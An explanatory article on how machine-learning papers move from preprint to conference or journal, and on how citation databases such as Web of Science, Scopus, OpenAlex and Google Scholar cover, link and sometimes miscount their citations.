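# Publication venue, database indexing and citation counts in machine-learning research

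## How machine-learning research is published and cited

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs that improve at a task by learning from data. Researchers share their results as preprints, conference papers and journal papers. A preprint is a version that authors post publicly, usually on the server arXiv, before formal publication or without it. A conference paper appears in the proceedings, the published collection of papers that the conference accepted, and a journal paper appears in a periodical. The conference or journal that formally publishes a paper is its venue. Services such as Google Scholar and Web of Science count how often later papers cite a paper, and universities, funders and governments use these counts to judge researchers, institutions and countries.

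Citations are harder to count in machine learning than in most sciences. Many of the field's best-known results first appeared at conferences, which older citation services cover poorly, and a paper may circulate in several versions at once.

### From preprint to proceedings

Faster R-CNN, a method for finding objects in images, appeared in all three forms. Shaoqing Ren, Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Jian Sun posted the paper on arXiv in June 2015, where anyone could read and cite it. They presented it at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) that December and published a longer version in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (IEEE TPAMI) in June 2017. Later authors may cite any of the three versions, each of which has its own date. When NeurIPS gave the paper its Test of Time award ten years after the conference, it reported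 more than 56,700 citations (NeurIPS, 2025).

Conference publication follows a fixed calendar. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a full-paper deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, twenty weeks later. The conference opens on 6 December, seven months after the deadline. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), about three reviewers read each paper in full, and their scores, together with the judgement of an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions), determine whether it is accepted.

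Luck plays a large part in whether a conference accepts a paper. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two independent committees, and Arbuzov and colleagues report that both times the second committee rejected roughly half of the papers the first had accepted. Researchers usually revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. If they posted a preprint, it stays online and can keep gathering citations, so a paper may already have a long citation record when a venue first accepts it.

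After a conference accepts a paper, the authors may write a journal version with more experiments or fuller proofs, though many never do. A few papers go from journal to conference instead. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers that journals had already accepted. The *Annals of Statistics* had published 8 of them and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) 16, while the other 64 came from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). These journals take submissions all year round. Because the invited papers already have a formal venue, their authors come to the conference for visibility and discussion.

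### Why a conference paper counts as finished

In most disciplines, researchers present unfinished work at conferences. They submit an extended abstract, which reviewers check lightly, and the journal article that follows is the publication that counts. *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science* (Freyne, Coyle and colleagues, 2010) explains that computer scientists submit full papers to conferences, that three to five outside reviewers assess each one, and that accepted papers are normally "archival", meaning that they are the permanent record of the research. Leading conferences can reject as many as 90% of submissions, although others accept more than they reject.

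The usual defence of conference publication is speed. Freyne and colleagues estimate that the time from submission to publication is often less than half as long for a conference as for a journal, which matters in a field where a result can become outdated within a year. Researchers who present in person also get immediate comments from other specialists. Once a full, reviewed paper is in the proceedings, a journal version takes months of work and may bring its authors little new recognition. Vrettas and Sanderson observe in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science* that journals in the discipline are often willing to publish extended conference papers, but that academics often choose not to write them, so some conferences have become the only record of the advances reported there.

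Conferences are unusually prominent in computer science. In 2010, the organisers of Australia's national research assessment drew up a list of journals and conferences covering every academic field. Vrettas and Sanderson sorted it by discipline and found that computer science supplied 1,489 of the 1,952 conferences (76%) but only 744 of the 20,712 journals (about 4%). Machine learning cannot be reliably separated from the rest of computer science in the list. Engineering, the next largest contributor of conferences, had 236 conferences and 1,462 journals. The 76% probably overstates the contrast somewhat, because the people who compiled the computer science entries seem to have included many minor conferences, while the engineers mostly listed their best ones. Still, no plausible correction would bring computer science close to engineering's ratio of about six journals to every conference.

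Some computer scientists object to the field's reliance on conferences. In 2009 Moshe Vardi argued that conference reviewing was not good enough for how heavily the field depended on it, and Lance Fortnow told computer scientists to "grow up" and move to journals, where deadlines and page limits would not affect the quality of the work. Others replied that journals were too slow. Machine-learning researchers have since created a partial compromise in TMLR, a journal that reviews papers as they are submitted, but the conferences remain much larger.

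### The venues and their growth

Three conferences cover machine learning in general: NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) covers images and video, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) covers language, and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) covers AI as a whole. Among journals, JMLR and TMLR publish all areas of machine learning, and IEEE TPAMI leans towards computer vision. *MasterSet* (Ratul, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gathered papers from the official websites of fifteen venues to test software that recommends references, and the collection gives a fair idea of the venues' relative sizes.

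| Venue | Papers | Years collected | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 28,829 | 2000–2025 | Conference |
| CVPR | 18,446 | 2013–2025 | Conference |
| AAAI | 17,755 | 2010–2025 | Conference |
| ICLR | 16,840 | 2013–2026 | Conference |
| ICML | 14,281 | 2013–2025 | Conference |
| ACL | 9,693 | 2017–2025 | Conference |
| JMLR | 3,932 | 2000–2025 | Journal |

Most rows cannot be compared directly because they cover different periods. NeurIPS and JMLR cover the same 26 years, in which the conference published more than seven times as many papers as the journal. The categories in the "Type" column can overlap, because AAAI publishes its conference papers as issues of an open-access journal.

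Most of these papers are recent. Ratul and colleagues count 207 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2005 and 5,803 in 2025, a 28-fold increase. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 5,290 acceptances out of 21,575 submissions for the main track alone. *NeurIPS 2026* (2026), an overview by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, gives 6,233 accepted items across all tracks for 2025 and 9,112 for 2026. The figure of 5,803 lies between the two 2025 totals, most likely because the proceedings also contain papers about datasets, which NeurIPS reviews in a separate track. A study that reports citations per NeurIPS paper has to choose which total to divide by.

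Submissions have grown even faster. NeurIPS received 9,122 in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. ICLR submissions rose fortyfold, from about 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), which uses the conference's public records. ICLR 2027 seems likely to receive more than 60,000. ICML 2026 accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). The conferences have kept their acceptance rates at around a quarter, so more submissions have meant more published papers.

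A conference's acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27% of all valid submissions. But many authors withdrew their papers, and the organisers rejected some without review. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) counts 13,763 papers that stayed in until a final decision, and ICLR accepted 39% of those. Both rates are accurate, so someone using acceptance rate as a sign of quality could make ICLR look either strict or fairly relaxed. For 2027, ICLR will also cap submissions at 20 per author and restrict authors who have never published at a major venue, and CVPR will set its cap at 25.

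Growth also increases the supply of citations, because every new paper brings a reference list. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, measured these lists across the history of NeurIPS. In 1987 the conference accepted fewer than 100 papers with about 11 references each, or around 1,000 references in total. In 2024 it accepted roughly 4,500 papers with an average of 55 references, slightly below the peak of 61 in 2022, for a total of close to 250,000. Not all of these references are to machine-learning papers, and many are to old ones, but a paper that appeared in 2022 still had a far larger supply of potential citations in its first two years than one from 1990 did.

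### Citations, counts and averages

A citation is a reference in one document to another, normally through an entry in the reference list. A paper's citation count is the number of documents that cite it. A document that builds its whole method on the paper and cites it repeatedly adds one to the count, as does a document that mentions it once in passing. Citation counts come from citation databases, which record papers and the references between them, so a count depends on the database and the date it was checked. NeurIPS did not name the database behind its count of 56,700 for Faster R-CNN. Another database might give a noticeably different number, since databases differ in the venues they include and in how they treat preprints.

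Very few papers come close to that figure. Citation counts are skewed, with most papers receiving few citations and a handful receiving far more. Ten invented papers, in two groups of five, can show how this affects an average. The mean is the total number of citations divided by the number of papers. The median is the citation count of the middle paper when the papers are ordered by citations, or halfway between the middle two counts if the number of papers is even.

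| Group | Citations of each paper | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 3, 5, 190 | 40 | 3 |
| B | 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 12 | 12 |
| All ten | | 26 | 7.5 |

Nine of the ten papers have fewer citations than the overall mean of 26, and one paper in group A has 73% of all the citations. Group A's mean is more than three times group B's, but without that paper it falls to 2.5. Group B's median is four times group A's, and in 20 of the 25 possible pairings of a paper from each group, the paper from B has more citations.

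The mean is suited to questions about totals, such as how many citations a funder's grants produced altogether, and there the paper with 190 citations rightly dominates. The median is a much better guide to how many citations a typical paper can expect. Reporting a mean can mislead readers who take it as a description of the typical paper.

Larger samples reduce the effect of a single highly cited paper on the mean but do not remove it. A paper with 56,700 citations would raise the mean by almost 11 across the 5,290 main-track papers of NeurIPS 2025, and by about 274 in a year the size of 2005, which had 207 papers.

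The skew has fairly simple causes. A citation count cannot drop below zero but has no upper limit. Researchers also find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper with many citations is easier to find and cite again. Some papers are also nearly compulsory to cite. Ratul and colleagues tried to identify the references that an author could not responsibly leave out, which include the methods a new method is compared with in experiments, the datasets it runs on and the earlier work it directly extends. When a dataset or method becomes standard, nearly everyone who uses it over the following years cites the paper that introduced it.

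### Who relies on the comparisons

Hiring and promotion committees look at where candidates have published and how many citations they have. Members of multidisciplinary committees may disregard conference papers, and Freyne and colleagues point out that this puts computer scientists at a disadvantage against researchers whose fields publish in journals. Funding agencies consult similar figures when they choose between applicants or review what past grants achieved. Governments use them to assess universities and to compare their country's research with that of other countries. Subject specialists graded thousands of journals and conferences by quality for Australia's 2010 assessment, but the organisers later dropped the practice.

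Such comparisons can easily go wrong, even when they don't involve citations. ELLIS reports that its members and students contributed to 1,187 items at NeurIPS 2026, up 48% from 804 the year before. The conference as a whole grew by 46% that year, as the overview also notes, so the network's share rose only from 12.9% to 13.0%. A reader who saw only the 48% increase would think that European machine learning had surged.

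Citation counts raise three questions. The first is whether conference papers collect more citations than journal papers, since a committee that disregards conferences may be discarding its best evidence or losing very little. The second is how to compare papers of different ages fairly, when older papers have had longer to gather citations but newer ones have entered a much bigger field. The third and hardest is how to interpret a citation gap between subfields, the parts of AI research that people mark out by method, topic or venue. If papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, average more citations than papers on classical methods such as decision trees, the reason may be that researchers find deep learning more useful. But deep-learning papers may also be newer, appear at different venues, have richer funders or come from different countries, and any of these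 could produce a gap even if the choice of method made no difference.

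## What citation databases include and how they count

A database can undercount a paper's citations in two ways. Its coverage, meaning the set of venues and papers it includes, may leave out documents that cite the paper. Its citation linking, which matches references to records, may also fail to connect a citing document's reference to the paper's record. A gap in coverage is fairly easy to notice because the missing document does not turn up in a search. A missing link is harder to notice because both papers turn up.

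If software links a reference to the wrong paper's record, that paper gains a citation and the cited paper loses one. A broader database can fill gaps in coverage, but it doesn't correct linking errors and may introduce new ones.

### What each database covers

Web of Science descends from the Science Citation Index, which started in 1963 with 613 journals (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*). It now includes separate indexes for established science journals (Science Citation Index Expanded, or SCI-Expanded), newer or less prominent journals (Emerging Sources Citation Index, or ESCI), and conferences (Conference Proceedings Citation Index, or CPCI). A researcher who reports using "Web of Science" may have searched all of these or only one, and a search of SCI-Expanded alone misses nearly all conference proceedings.

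Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier launched in 2004, lists more journals than Web of Science. It has included many conferences since 2004, while Web of Science added them only from September 2008, according to *To Be or Not To Be Cited in Computer Science* (De Sutter and van den Oord, 2012). The owners of both databases choose which venues to include, and a paper normally gets in only if its venue does.

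Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Delgado López-Cózar (2018), in *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, measured what selective indexing leaves out. They took 2,515 papers from 2006 that Google Scholar listed as the most cited in their specialities and searched for each one in the two selective databases, Web of Science and Scopus, in June 2017. Of the 570 papers in engineering and computer science, Web of Science lacked 66 (11.6%), including 40 conference papers. Scopus lacked 14 (2.5%), including 4 conference papers.

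Those percentages cover a much wider area than machine learning, and papers from before the deep-learning boom, so they are a poor guide to today's gaps. The reasons for the gaps are more likely to still apply. Across all fields, 56% of the papers missing from Web of Science had appeared in venues that it later added without including the older volumes. Another 24% had appeared in venues that it already covered, but with some volumes or issues missing.

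Google Scholar's software crawls the web and indexes whatever looks like a scholarly document, including preprints, theses and technical reports, rather than selecting venues. Its coverage is very broad, but it has little control over quality. Labbé showed in 2010 how to raise papers' citation counts by getting Google Scholar to index other, fake papers, as Rodrigues, Lopes and Batista (2025) recount in *Detecting incoherent citation data among three bibliometric platforms*.

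OpenAlex is a free database that a nonprofit organisation launched in 2022, after Microsoft closed a similar service. It held 271.3 million works in November 2025, plus another 192 million records of lower quality, according to Borrego and Urbano. Most of its data come from Microsoft's old collection and from Crossref, an agency where publishers register their publications. Its weak point is missing references. About 64% of the main records have none, and a record without references cannot add to any other paper's citation count. Some of those documents have no reference list, but many have one that is missing from the record.

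OpenAlex's reference data are better for papers that the commercial databases also include. Borrego and Urbano report that Culbert and colleagues counted 586 million references in OpenAlex for 16.8 million of these papers, compared with 725 million in Web of Science and 727 million in Scopus. OpenAlex drops references to documents it does not include, while the other two keep them, so much of this 19% gap may not affect citation counts for papers in OpenAlex.

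Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, also includes preprints and conference papers. DBLP is a computer science bibliography, useful mainly as a list of published papers. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) used DBLP's July 2024 edition, which listed about 7.03 million papers from 13,007 conferences and 2,031 journals. The study took its citations from OpenAlex, where only 3.72 million of the DBLP papers (53%) had a unique match.

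The other 47% may still be in OpenAlex. Nakajima and colleagues required the same publication year in both databases, so a paper listed in OpenAlex under its preprint's year could fail to match. They also found that many computer science venue names in OpenAlex were missing or not properly distinguished from one another, so a search by venue name would miss papers that the database contains.

| Database | What it includes | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR |
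|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Selected journals, with selected conferences in a separate index | Current coverage unclear; outside SCI-Expanded |
| Scopus | Selected journals and conferences | Current coverage unclear |
| OpenAlex | Works from Crossref, repositories and Microsoft's old data | Includes papers from all three, but venue names are unreliable |
| Semantic Scholar | Journal papers, conference papers and preprints | Includes all three, with gaps and extra records |
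| Google Scholar | Whatever its crawler finds | Includes all three |
| DBLP | Computer science publications | Includes all three |

It is unclear how fully Web of Science and Scopus now cover the three main machine-learning conferences. The safest test is to search each database by title for a few accepted papers from each year of each conference, because a database can list a conference and still lack some of its years.

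### Papers without DOIs

A DOI is a permanent identifier that a publisher registers for a publication. Two references with the same DOI point to the same paper even if their titles are spelled differently, so DOIs make linking much more reliable. Many computer science conferences never registered any. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023) found in *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)* that about 260,000, or 81%, of the roughly 320,000 open-access conference papers in the November 2022 edition of DBLP had no DOI.

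The figure covers only open-access papers, across all of computer science. Publishers such as IEEE and ACM generally register DOIs for their proceedings, so the share for all conference papers would be lower. But machine learning relies heavily on open-access proceedings. The 2017 proceedings version of the NeurIPS paper "Attention Is All You Need" had no DOI when OpenAlex users looked into its record in December 2025. It is unclear which of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR register DOIs for new papers, and a conference that starts doing so may not add them to its older volumes.

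Missing DOIs distort citation counts most in datasets that store each citation as a pair of DOIs, as Koloveas and colleagues say most open ones do. These datasets omit every citation to or from a paper without a DOI. About 19% of the 320,000 papers have DOIs, so if the papers cited one another at random, only about 4% of the citations (0.19 × 0.19) would be between two papers with DOIs. The real share is probably higher, because papers from conferences with DOIs probably cite each other more often than they would at random. Still, a comparison of AI subfields that relies on DOIs will undercount those that publish at conferences without them.

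### From a reference to a counted citation

To record a citation, a database has to turn an entry in a paper's reference list into a link between that paper's record and the cited work's record. It first needs the list, which may come from the publisher or from software that reads the PDF. References can go missing at this step. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a comparison of database reference counts with the publisher's reference lists for about 100,000 papers. Web of Science had fewer references than the publisher for 19.3% of the papers, while Scopus had the same number for 96.4%.

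A publisher's reference list can also contain extra references. Besançon and colleagues, whom Borrego and Urbano cite, examined three journals from one publisher and found that at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref did not appear in the articles. Databases that relied on Crossref's data copied these invented citations.

Software then has to split each reference into authors, title, venue, year and pages. Mistakes by authors make this harder, and studies that Rodrigues and colleagues review found errors in 25% to 54% of references. Software also introduces errors. Web of Science, for example, has turned the digit 0 in some DOIs into the letter O, and a DOI with one wrong character can't be used to match a reference to the cited paper.

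Ratul and colleagues ran into worse problems when they extracted references from the papers in their MasterSet collection. Their main program sometimes renumbered a reference list in the order the works were mentioned in the text. A mention of reference 13 could then lead to the wrong paper, with no sign of an error in the output. The program also failed on papers that label references with letters and years, because it converted the labels in the text to plain numbers but left the list unchanged. To avoid such faults, the researchers processed about 6% of their papers with a second program, GROBID. Any database that extracts references from PDFs has to solve the same problems.

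The database then has to find the cited paper's record. Koloveas and colleagues looked for a DOI first and searched by title if that failed. They processed about 1.05 million references from 59,663 conference and workshop papers and matched 511,842 of them, or 49%, to a paper in DBLP. Many of the rest must have pointed to books, websites or work outside computer science, which DBLP doesn't list, so the 49% doesn't measure how often the matching succeeded. A strict rule for comparing titles misses references with typing errors, while a loose one can treat different papers with nearly identical titles as the same paper.

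Finally, the database adds one to the citation count of the matching record. If the cited paper has two records, its citations may be split between them, and the same reference may count twice if the citing paper has two records.

### The record of "Attention Is All You Need"

"Attention Is All You Need", published at NeurIPS in 2017, introduced the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. OpenAlex listed it as a preprint from 2025, and in December of that year Srivatsa (2025) asked on OpenAlex's user forum, in *Older works referencing newer works*, why a paper published in 2020 cited one from 2025. OpenAlex showed fewer than 7,000 citations to "Attention Is All You Need", while Google Scholar showed more than 200,000 and had combined around 70 versions of the paper into one record.

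Other forum users traced the fault. The 2020 paper had cited the NeurIPS proceedings correctly, giving the authors, title, pages and year but no DOI, because none existed. Its publisher passed the reference to Crossref in that form. Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University concluded that OpenAlex had then automatically assigned the cited paper a DOI from an unreliable preprint server. That server had registered eight DOIs for copies of the paper, all of which led to dead pages, and had given the upload date as the publication date, which OpenAlex copied along with everything else.

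OpenAlex had a record for the paper all along but linked it to the wrong DOI. That error explains the date and the label, but it doesn't by itself explain why so many citations were missing. Crossref showed no citations for the wrong DOI, so the nearly 7,000 in OpenAlex must have come from its own matching of references. The missing citations may have been lost in matching, been credited to other copies of the paper, or come from documents that OpenAlex does not include. Google Scholar selects documents too loosely for its total to be the true figure, but removing unsuitable documents could not plausibly reduce it to 7,000.

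The discussion ended on 18 December 2025 without a reply from OpenAlex, and it is unclear whether the record has been repaired. In May 2026, Nathan (2026) described a similar problem in *Issue Report*. OpenAlex had labelled a 2021 journal article a preprint and listed 2 citations for it, compared with 20 in Web of Science, 23 in Scopus and 27 in Google Scholar.

Schubert suggested an automatic check for papers that receive many citations from older documents. He had already come across such records in February 2025, when he asked about an article with an inflated citation count in *Publications with many more citations in OpenAlex than in other databases* (Schubert, 2025). Most of the papers citing that article were older than it was. The check would have caught the Transformer paper. In machine learning, it would need to allow for some early citations, because authors often cite a preprint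 a year or more before a venue formally publishes it.

### Citations that go to the wrong paper

An error in one field of the publisher Springer Nature's data can credit citations to the wrong articles on a large scale. The publisher's online-only journals identify each article by a number instead of by pages. Kriváchy (2025), in *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals*, found that the service through which other organisations fetch the publisher's data omits this number in most formats and gives every article a starting page of 1. Software that mistakes the starting page for the article number will then credit the citation to Article 1 of the volume.

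Dietrich Rordorf, writing about the publisher MDPI's experience, followed one reference through this process. An article in an MDPI journal cited a 2018 *Nature Communications* paper on nitrogen fixation. The reference gave the paper's location as pages 1–8 instead of its article number, 3485, apparently because the PDF is eight pages long. One service that distributes the citing article's text then replaced the reference's correct identifier with that of Article 1 in the same volume, a paper on the feathers of birds of paradise.

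The feather paper has collected many such citations. Retraction Watch's *Bug in Springer Nature metadata may be causing 'significant, systemic' citation inflation* lists more than 7,000 citations on the journal's website, 1,323 in Scopus, 584 in Google Scholar and 582 in Web of Science. Lokman Meho, a specialist in citation data, checked the Scopus records of this paper and three other *Nature Communications* papers with more than 1,000 citations each. For each of the four, fewer than 250 of the recorded references actually cited the paper. Scopus, a selective database, thus contained the same kind of error as the open ones, although Meho found at least one case that the missing article numbers did not seem to explain.

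Kriváchy found that, in both *Nature Communications* and *Scientific Reports*, 5 of the 10 most cited articles were the first article of a volume, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The estimate that the fault affects millions of authors is less certain, because it extrapolates from a few large journals to others that the study did not count. Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that incomplete data could make the conclusions misleading, and that it was examining the matter.

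Machine-learning researchers also publish in these journals, but nobody has measured how many of their citations have been credited to the wrong paper. If the wrong paper is in the same journal, the journal's total and mean do not change. The median can fall, because many papers each lose a few citations while a few papers at the top gain a great many. A study based only on journal averages would miss the problem, and a list of the most cited papers could be badly wrong.

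### How many links are missing

To measure lost links, a researcher has to separate them from gaps in coverage. De Sutter and van den Oord did this by considering only citations for which a database already contained both papers. They called such citations relevant and calculated the share that the database had failed to record:

missing share = relevant citations not recorded ÷ all relevant citations

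If Web of Science includes a paper and two documents that cite it, but links only one of them to the paper, the share of missing citations is 50%. If a third document cites the paper but is not in Web of Science, the share stays the same.

In April 2011, researchers tested how many citations Web of Science misses, using the publications of 14 editors-in-chief of computer science journals. Their program collected 36,931 citations from Google Scholar and Web of Science, including 18,342 that Web of Science should have recorded. It lacked 8,673 of these, or 47%. Because Google Scholar also makes mistakes, the researchers checked 210 of the missing citations by hand. They found that 19 were not actually missing and reduced their count of missing citations by 9.5%, which still left more than 40% unrecorded.

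The losses were especially large for citations to conference papers, which the researchers attributed to poor reference-reading software. They also tested whether Web of Science had added the conferences years late, after processing the papers that cited them. They checked 14 conference papers that had no citations in Web of Science but many in Google Scholar. In each case Web of Science had recorded citations to other papers from the same edition of the conference, so late entry was probably not the main cause.

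The missing links changed the editors' ranking by h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of an author's papers have at least h citations each. In Web of Science, the editor Ooi had an h-index of 11, and 4 of those 11 papers were conference papers. After correction the h-index was 20, with 15 conference papers, and Ooi moved from next to last among the editors to third. Zomaya's h-index rose only from 12 to 13. Because the errors are so uneven, a committee cannot correct for them by adding the same percentage to everyone's count.

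These figures are 15 years old and describe computer science as a whole. More recently, Rodrigues and colleagues compared Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex using papers from all fields at Iscte, a university in Lisbon. They counted a citation as missing from a database only if the database contained the citing document. For papers published in 2021, an average of 13.18% of a paper's citations were missing from Web of Science and 6.52% from Scopus.

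The Web of Science average gives a paper with two citations the same weight as one with 200. Across all citations, 407 of 4,525 were missing, or 9.0%. That is far below the 2011 figure, but it does not show that Web of Science improved by that much, because Rodrigues and colleagues had less chance of spotting missing links. They did not use Google Scholar, which had supplied most of the evidence in the older test. They could also use only the 12,500 of their 52,000 papers that had DOIs. Papers without DOIs are the hardest to link and are common at machine-learning conferences, so the share of citations missing there may well be higher.

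### Several versions of one paper

Preprints make counting harder even when every reference leads to a real version of the right paper. When a paper has three versions, as Faster R-CNN does, a database can keep three separate records or merge them into one, and this choice affects the citation count. For example, an invented paper might be cited by 100 documents, of which 50 cite only the preprint, 30 only the conference paper, 10 only the journal article, and 10 both the conference paper and the journal article.

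| How the database treats the versions | Citations shown |
|---|---|
| Preprint record only | 50 |
| Conference record only | 40 |
| Journal record only | 20 |
| Adds the three records together | 110 |
| Merges the records and counts each citing document once | 100 |

Adding the citation counts of the preprint and the journal article counts ten documents twice. Someone who evaluates only the journal article will see 20 citations, although 100 documents cite the work. The count can also rise to 140 if 40 of those 100 documents have separate preprint and published records that the database does not merge.

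Merging is usually the better choice if the versions are sufficiently alike. De Sutter and van den Oord found that Google Scholar confused conference papers with technical reports and theses that had the same title and authors. These longer documents had no page limit and therefore had longer reference lists, so Google Scholar recorded the conference papers as citing works that they did not cite. A merged record also needs a single date, which affects any calculation that uses the paper's age.

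OpenAlex has sometimes failed to merge duplicate records. Borrego and Urbano found two records for the same *Nature* article, one with 66,550 citations and the other with 3,729. The journal's website showed 3,473, so the larger number was almost certainly an error, and adding the two counts together would have been even less accurate.

Version problems also affect which papers a database lists under a conference. Ratul and colleagues queried Semantic Scholar for the papers of four conferences, year by year, and compared the results with the official proceedings. A record is extra if it matches no main-conference paper, and a paper is missing if the conference published it but Semantic Scholar did not return it.

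| Conference | Years tested | Extra records | Missing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 2010–2025 | 7,861 | 6,715 |
| NeurIPS | 2000–2024 | 2,622 | 2,105 |
| ICLR | 2013–2025 | 6,677 | 6,343 |
| ICML | 2013–2025 | 2,662 | 5,890 |
| Total | | 19,822 | 21,053 |

The extra records included workshop papers, duplicates caused by preprints, and entries for whole volumes of proceedings. Tens of thousands of records were wrong, but the two totals are close, so someone who checked only the number of papers might miss the errors.

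Searching Semantic Scholar by venue missed 41% of the 14,281 papers ICML published in the years tested. The very high numbers of missing papers for 2024 and 2025 came from delays in adding new papers, while older years had smaller, lasting gaps. For NeurIPS 2023, the search missed 351 papers and returned 381 extra records. Some of the missing papers may be in the database as arXiv preprints, without the conference's name. Their citations would still be recorded, but a search by venue would leave them out of the conference's average.

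### What the database does to a "most cited" list

The effect of coverage is clearest in lists of the most cited papers. Ezugwu, Greeff and Ho (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study of Groundbreaking Machine Learning Research*, searched SCI-Expanded for machine-learning publications with at least 100 citations by the end of 2022. They found 4,851, of which 85% were journal articles, 14% were reviews and only 3.7% were proceedings papers. Web of Science also classed all 180 proceedings papers as articles, so the categories overlap. Most of the 180 were probably conference papers published in journals, so the 3.7% is a poor measure of how many highly cited papers appeared in proceedings such as those of NeurIPS.

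The ten most cited articles all came from journals. The paper on scikit-learn, a software library, ranked first with 29,958 citations, followed by the papers on LIBSVM, also software, and dropout, a technique for training neural networks. Neither "Attention Is All You Need" nor the paper on ResNet, a very deep neural network for recognising images, appeared. "Gradient-based learning applied to document recognition", a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, was excluded because Web of Science classed it as a review. Its 24,111 citations would have put it third.

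Besides coverage, the search terms also contributed to the absences. Ezugwu and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords for the phrase "machine learning" and close variants, but the abstracts of the ResNet and Transformer papers do not contain it. Adding the conference index might not have brought them in. Ezugwu and colleagues still describe their data as the most cited papers from leading conferences and journals, which a search of SCI-Expanded alone cannot deliver. Ezugwu, Ho and colleagues (2024) make the same claim about data from the same index in *Classical Machine Learning*, a follow-up on older methods.

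A comparison across several databases produced a very different list. In *the most-cited papers of the twenty-first century*, Pearson, Ledford and colleagues (2025) ranked the 25 most cited papers in all of science for the journal *Nature*. They took the median across five databases, as Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post*. ResNet came first. AlexNet, the 2012 NeurIPS paper that helped set off the deep-learning boom, came eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*.

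A blog post with the same title as the *Nature* article, *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (2025), labels nine of the 25 papers as AI, though one, on the statistical software lme4, is a doubtful choice. Five of the nine first appeared at conferences: ResNet, AlexNet, "Attention Is All You Need", the image-analysis network U-Net and the ImageNet dataset. Only two of the nine, scikit-learn and random forests, are also in the top ten from SCI-Expanded. The lists differ in search method and end date as well as database, but a list without the five conference papers poorly represents what machine-learning researchers cite.

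Taking the median protects a ranking against a single bad record. With five databases, the median is the third-highest count, so one count that is far too low, like OpenAlex's for the Transformer paper, can move the median no further than the neighbouring value. The median does not help when most of the databases share a fault, which can easily happen when several of them draw on Crossref.

The choice of database has less effect on how papers rank by citation count when all the databases include them. For highly cited engineering and computer science papers from 2006, Martín-Martín and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between Google Scholar and Web of Science and 0.92 between Google Scholar and Scopus, where 1 would mean identical order. In chemistry and materials science, where journals dominate, both correlations were 0.99. Each correlation covers only papers found in both databases,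 and in engineering and computer science most of the papers missing from Web of Science were conference papers.

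## Whether conference papers or journal papers are cited more

Between 2005 and 2010, four studies compared how many citations conference and journal papers receive in computer science, and their results conflicted. Much of the disagreement comes from the databases they used and the venues they compared. Only one focused on AI and machine learning, while the others covered computer science in general or a different branch of it.

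### The conflicting results

Conferences did best in database research. *Comparing the scientific impact of conference and journal publications in computer science* (Rahm, 2008) reviews a 2005 study by Rahm and Andreas Thor. They used Google Scholar citations to compare the two leading database conferences, SIGMOD and VLDB, with two leading journals, *ACM Transactions on Database Systems* and the *VLDB Journal*, from 1994 to 2003. They excluded self-citations and items that were not research papers, such as demonstrations and panels. A recount in December 2007 confirmed their findings.

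In *The role of conference publications in computer science*, Franceschet (2010) searched Web of Science, including its then-new conference index, for papers from 2005 and 2006 on ten popular topics, such as data mining, security and neural networks. The study counted citations to these papers up to August 2009. Journal papers were cited much more than conference papers, and Franceschet advised computer scientists to publish a few polished journal articles instead of many hasty conference papers.

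Chen and Konstan (2010), in *Conference Paper Selectivity and Impact*, used records from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many journals and proceedings. They compared 14,017 full papers from 600 conferences with 10,277 articles from 1,508 journal issues, all published between 1970 and 2005. They counted the citations each paper received within two years, again excluding self-citations.

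Freyne and colleagues published the study of AI and machine learning in 2010. An earlier version, *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications* (Freyne, Coyle and colleagues, 2009), gives figures for each venue. In early 2008, the researchers looked up Google Scholar citations for 3,258 papers from 15 conferences and 5,506 from 15 journals, all published between 2000 and 2003. They reported the median citation count for each venue, while the other studies reported means.

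| Study | Database | Measure | Conference papers | Journal papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahm and Thor | Google Scholar | Mean | 59 | 28 |
| Franceschet | Web of Science | Mean | 0.71 | 5.41 |
| Chen and Konstan | ACM records | Mean after two years | 2.15 | 1.53 |
| Freyne and colleagues | Google Scholar | Median of each venue | 3 to 20 | 4 to 35 |

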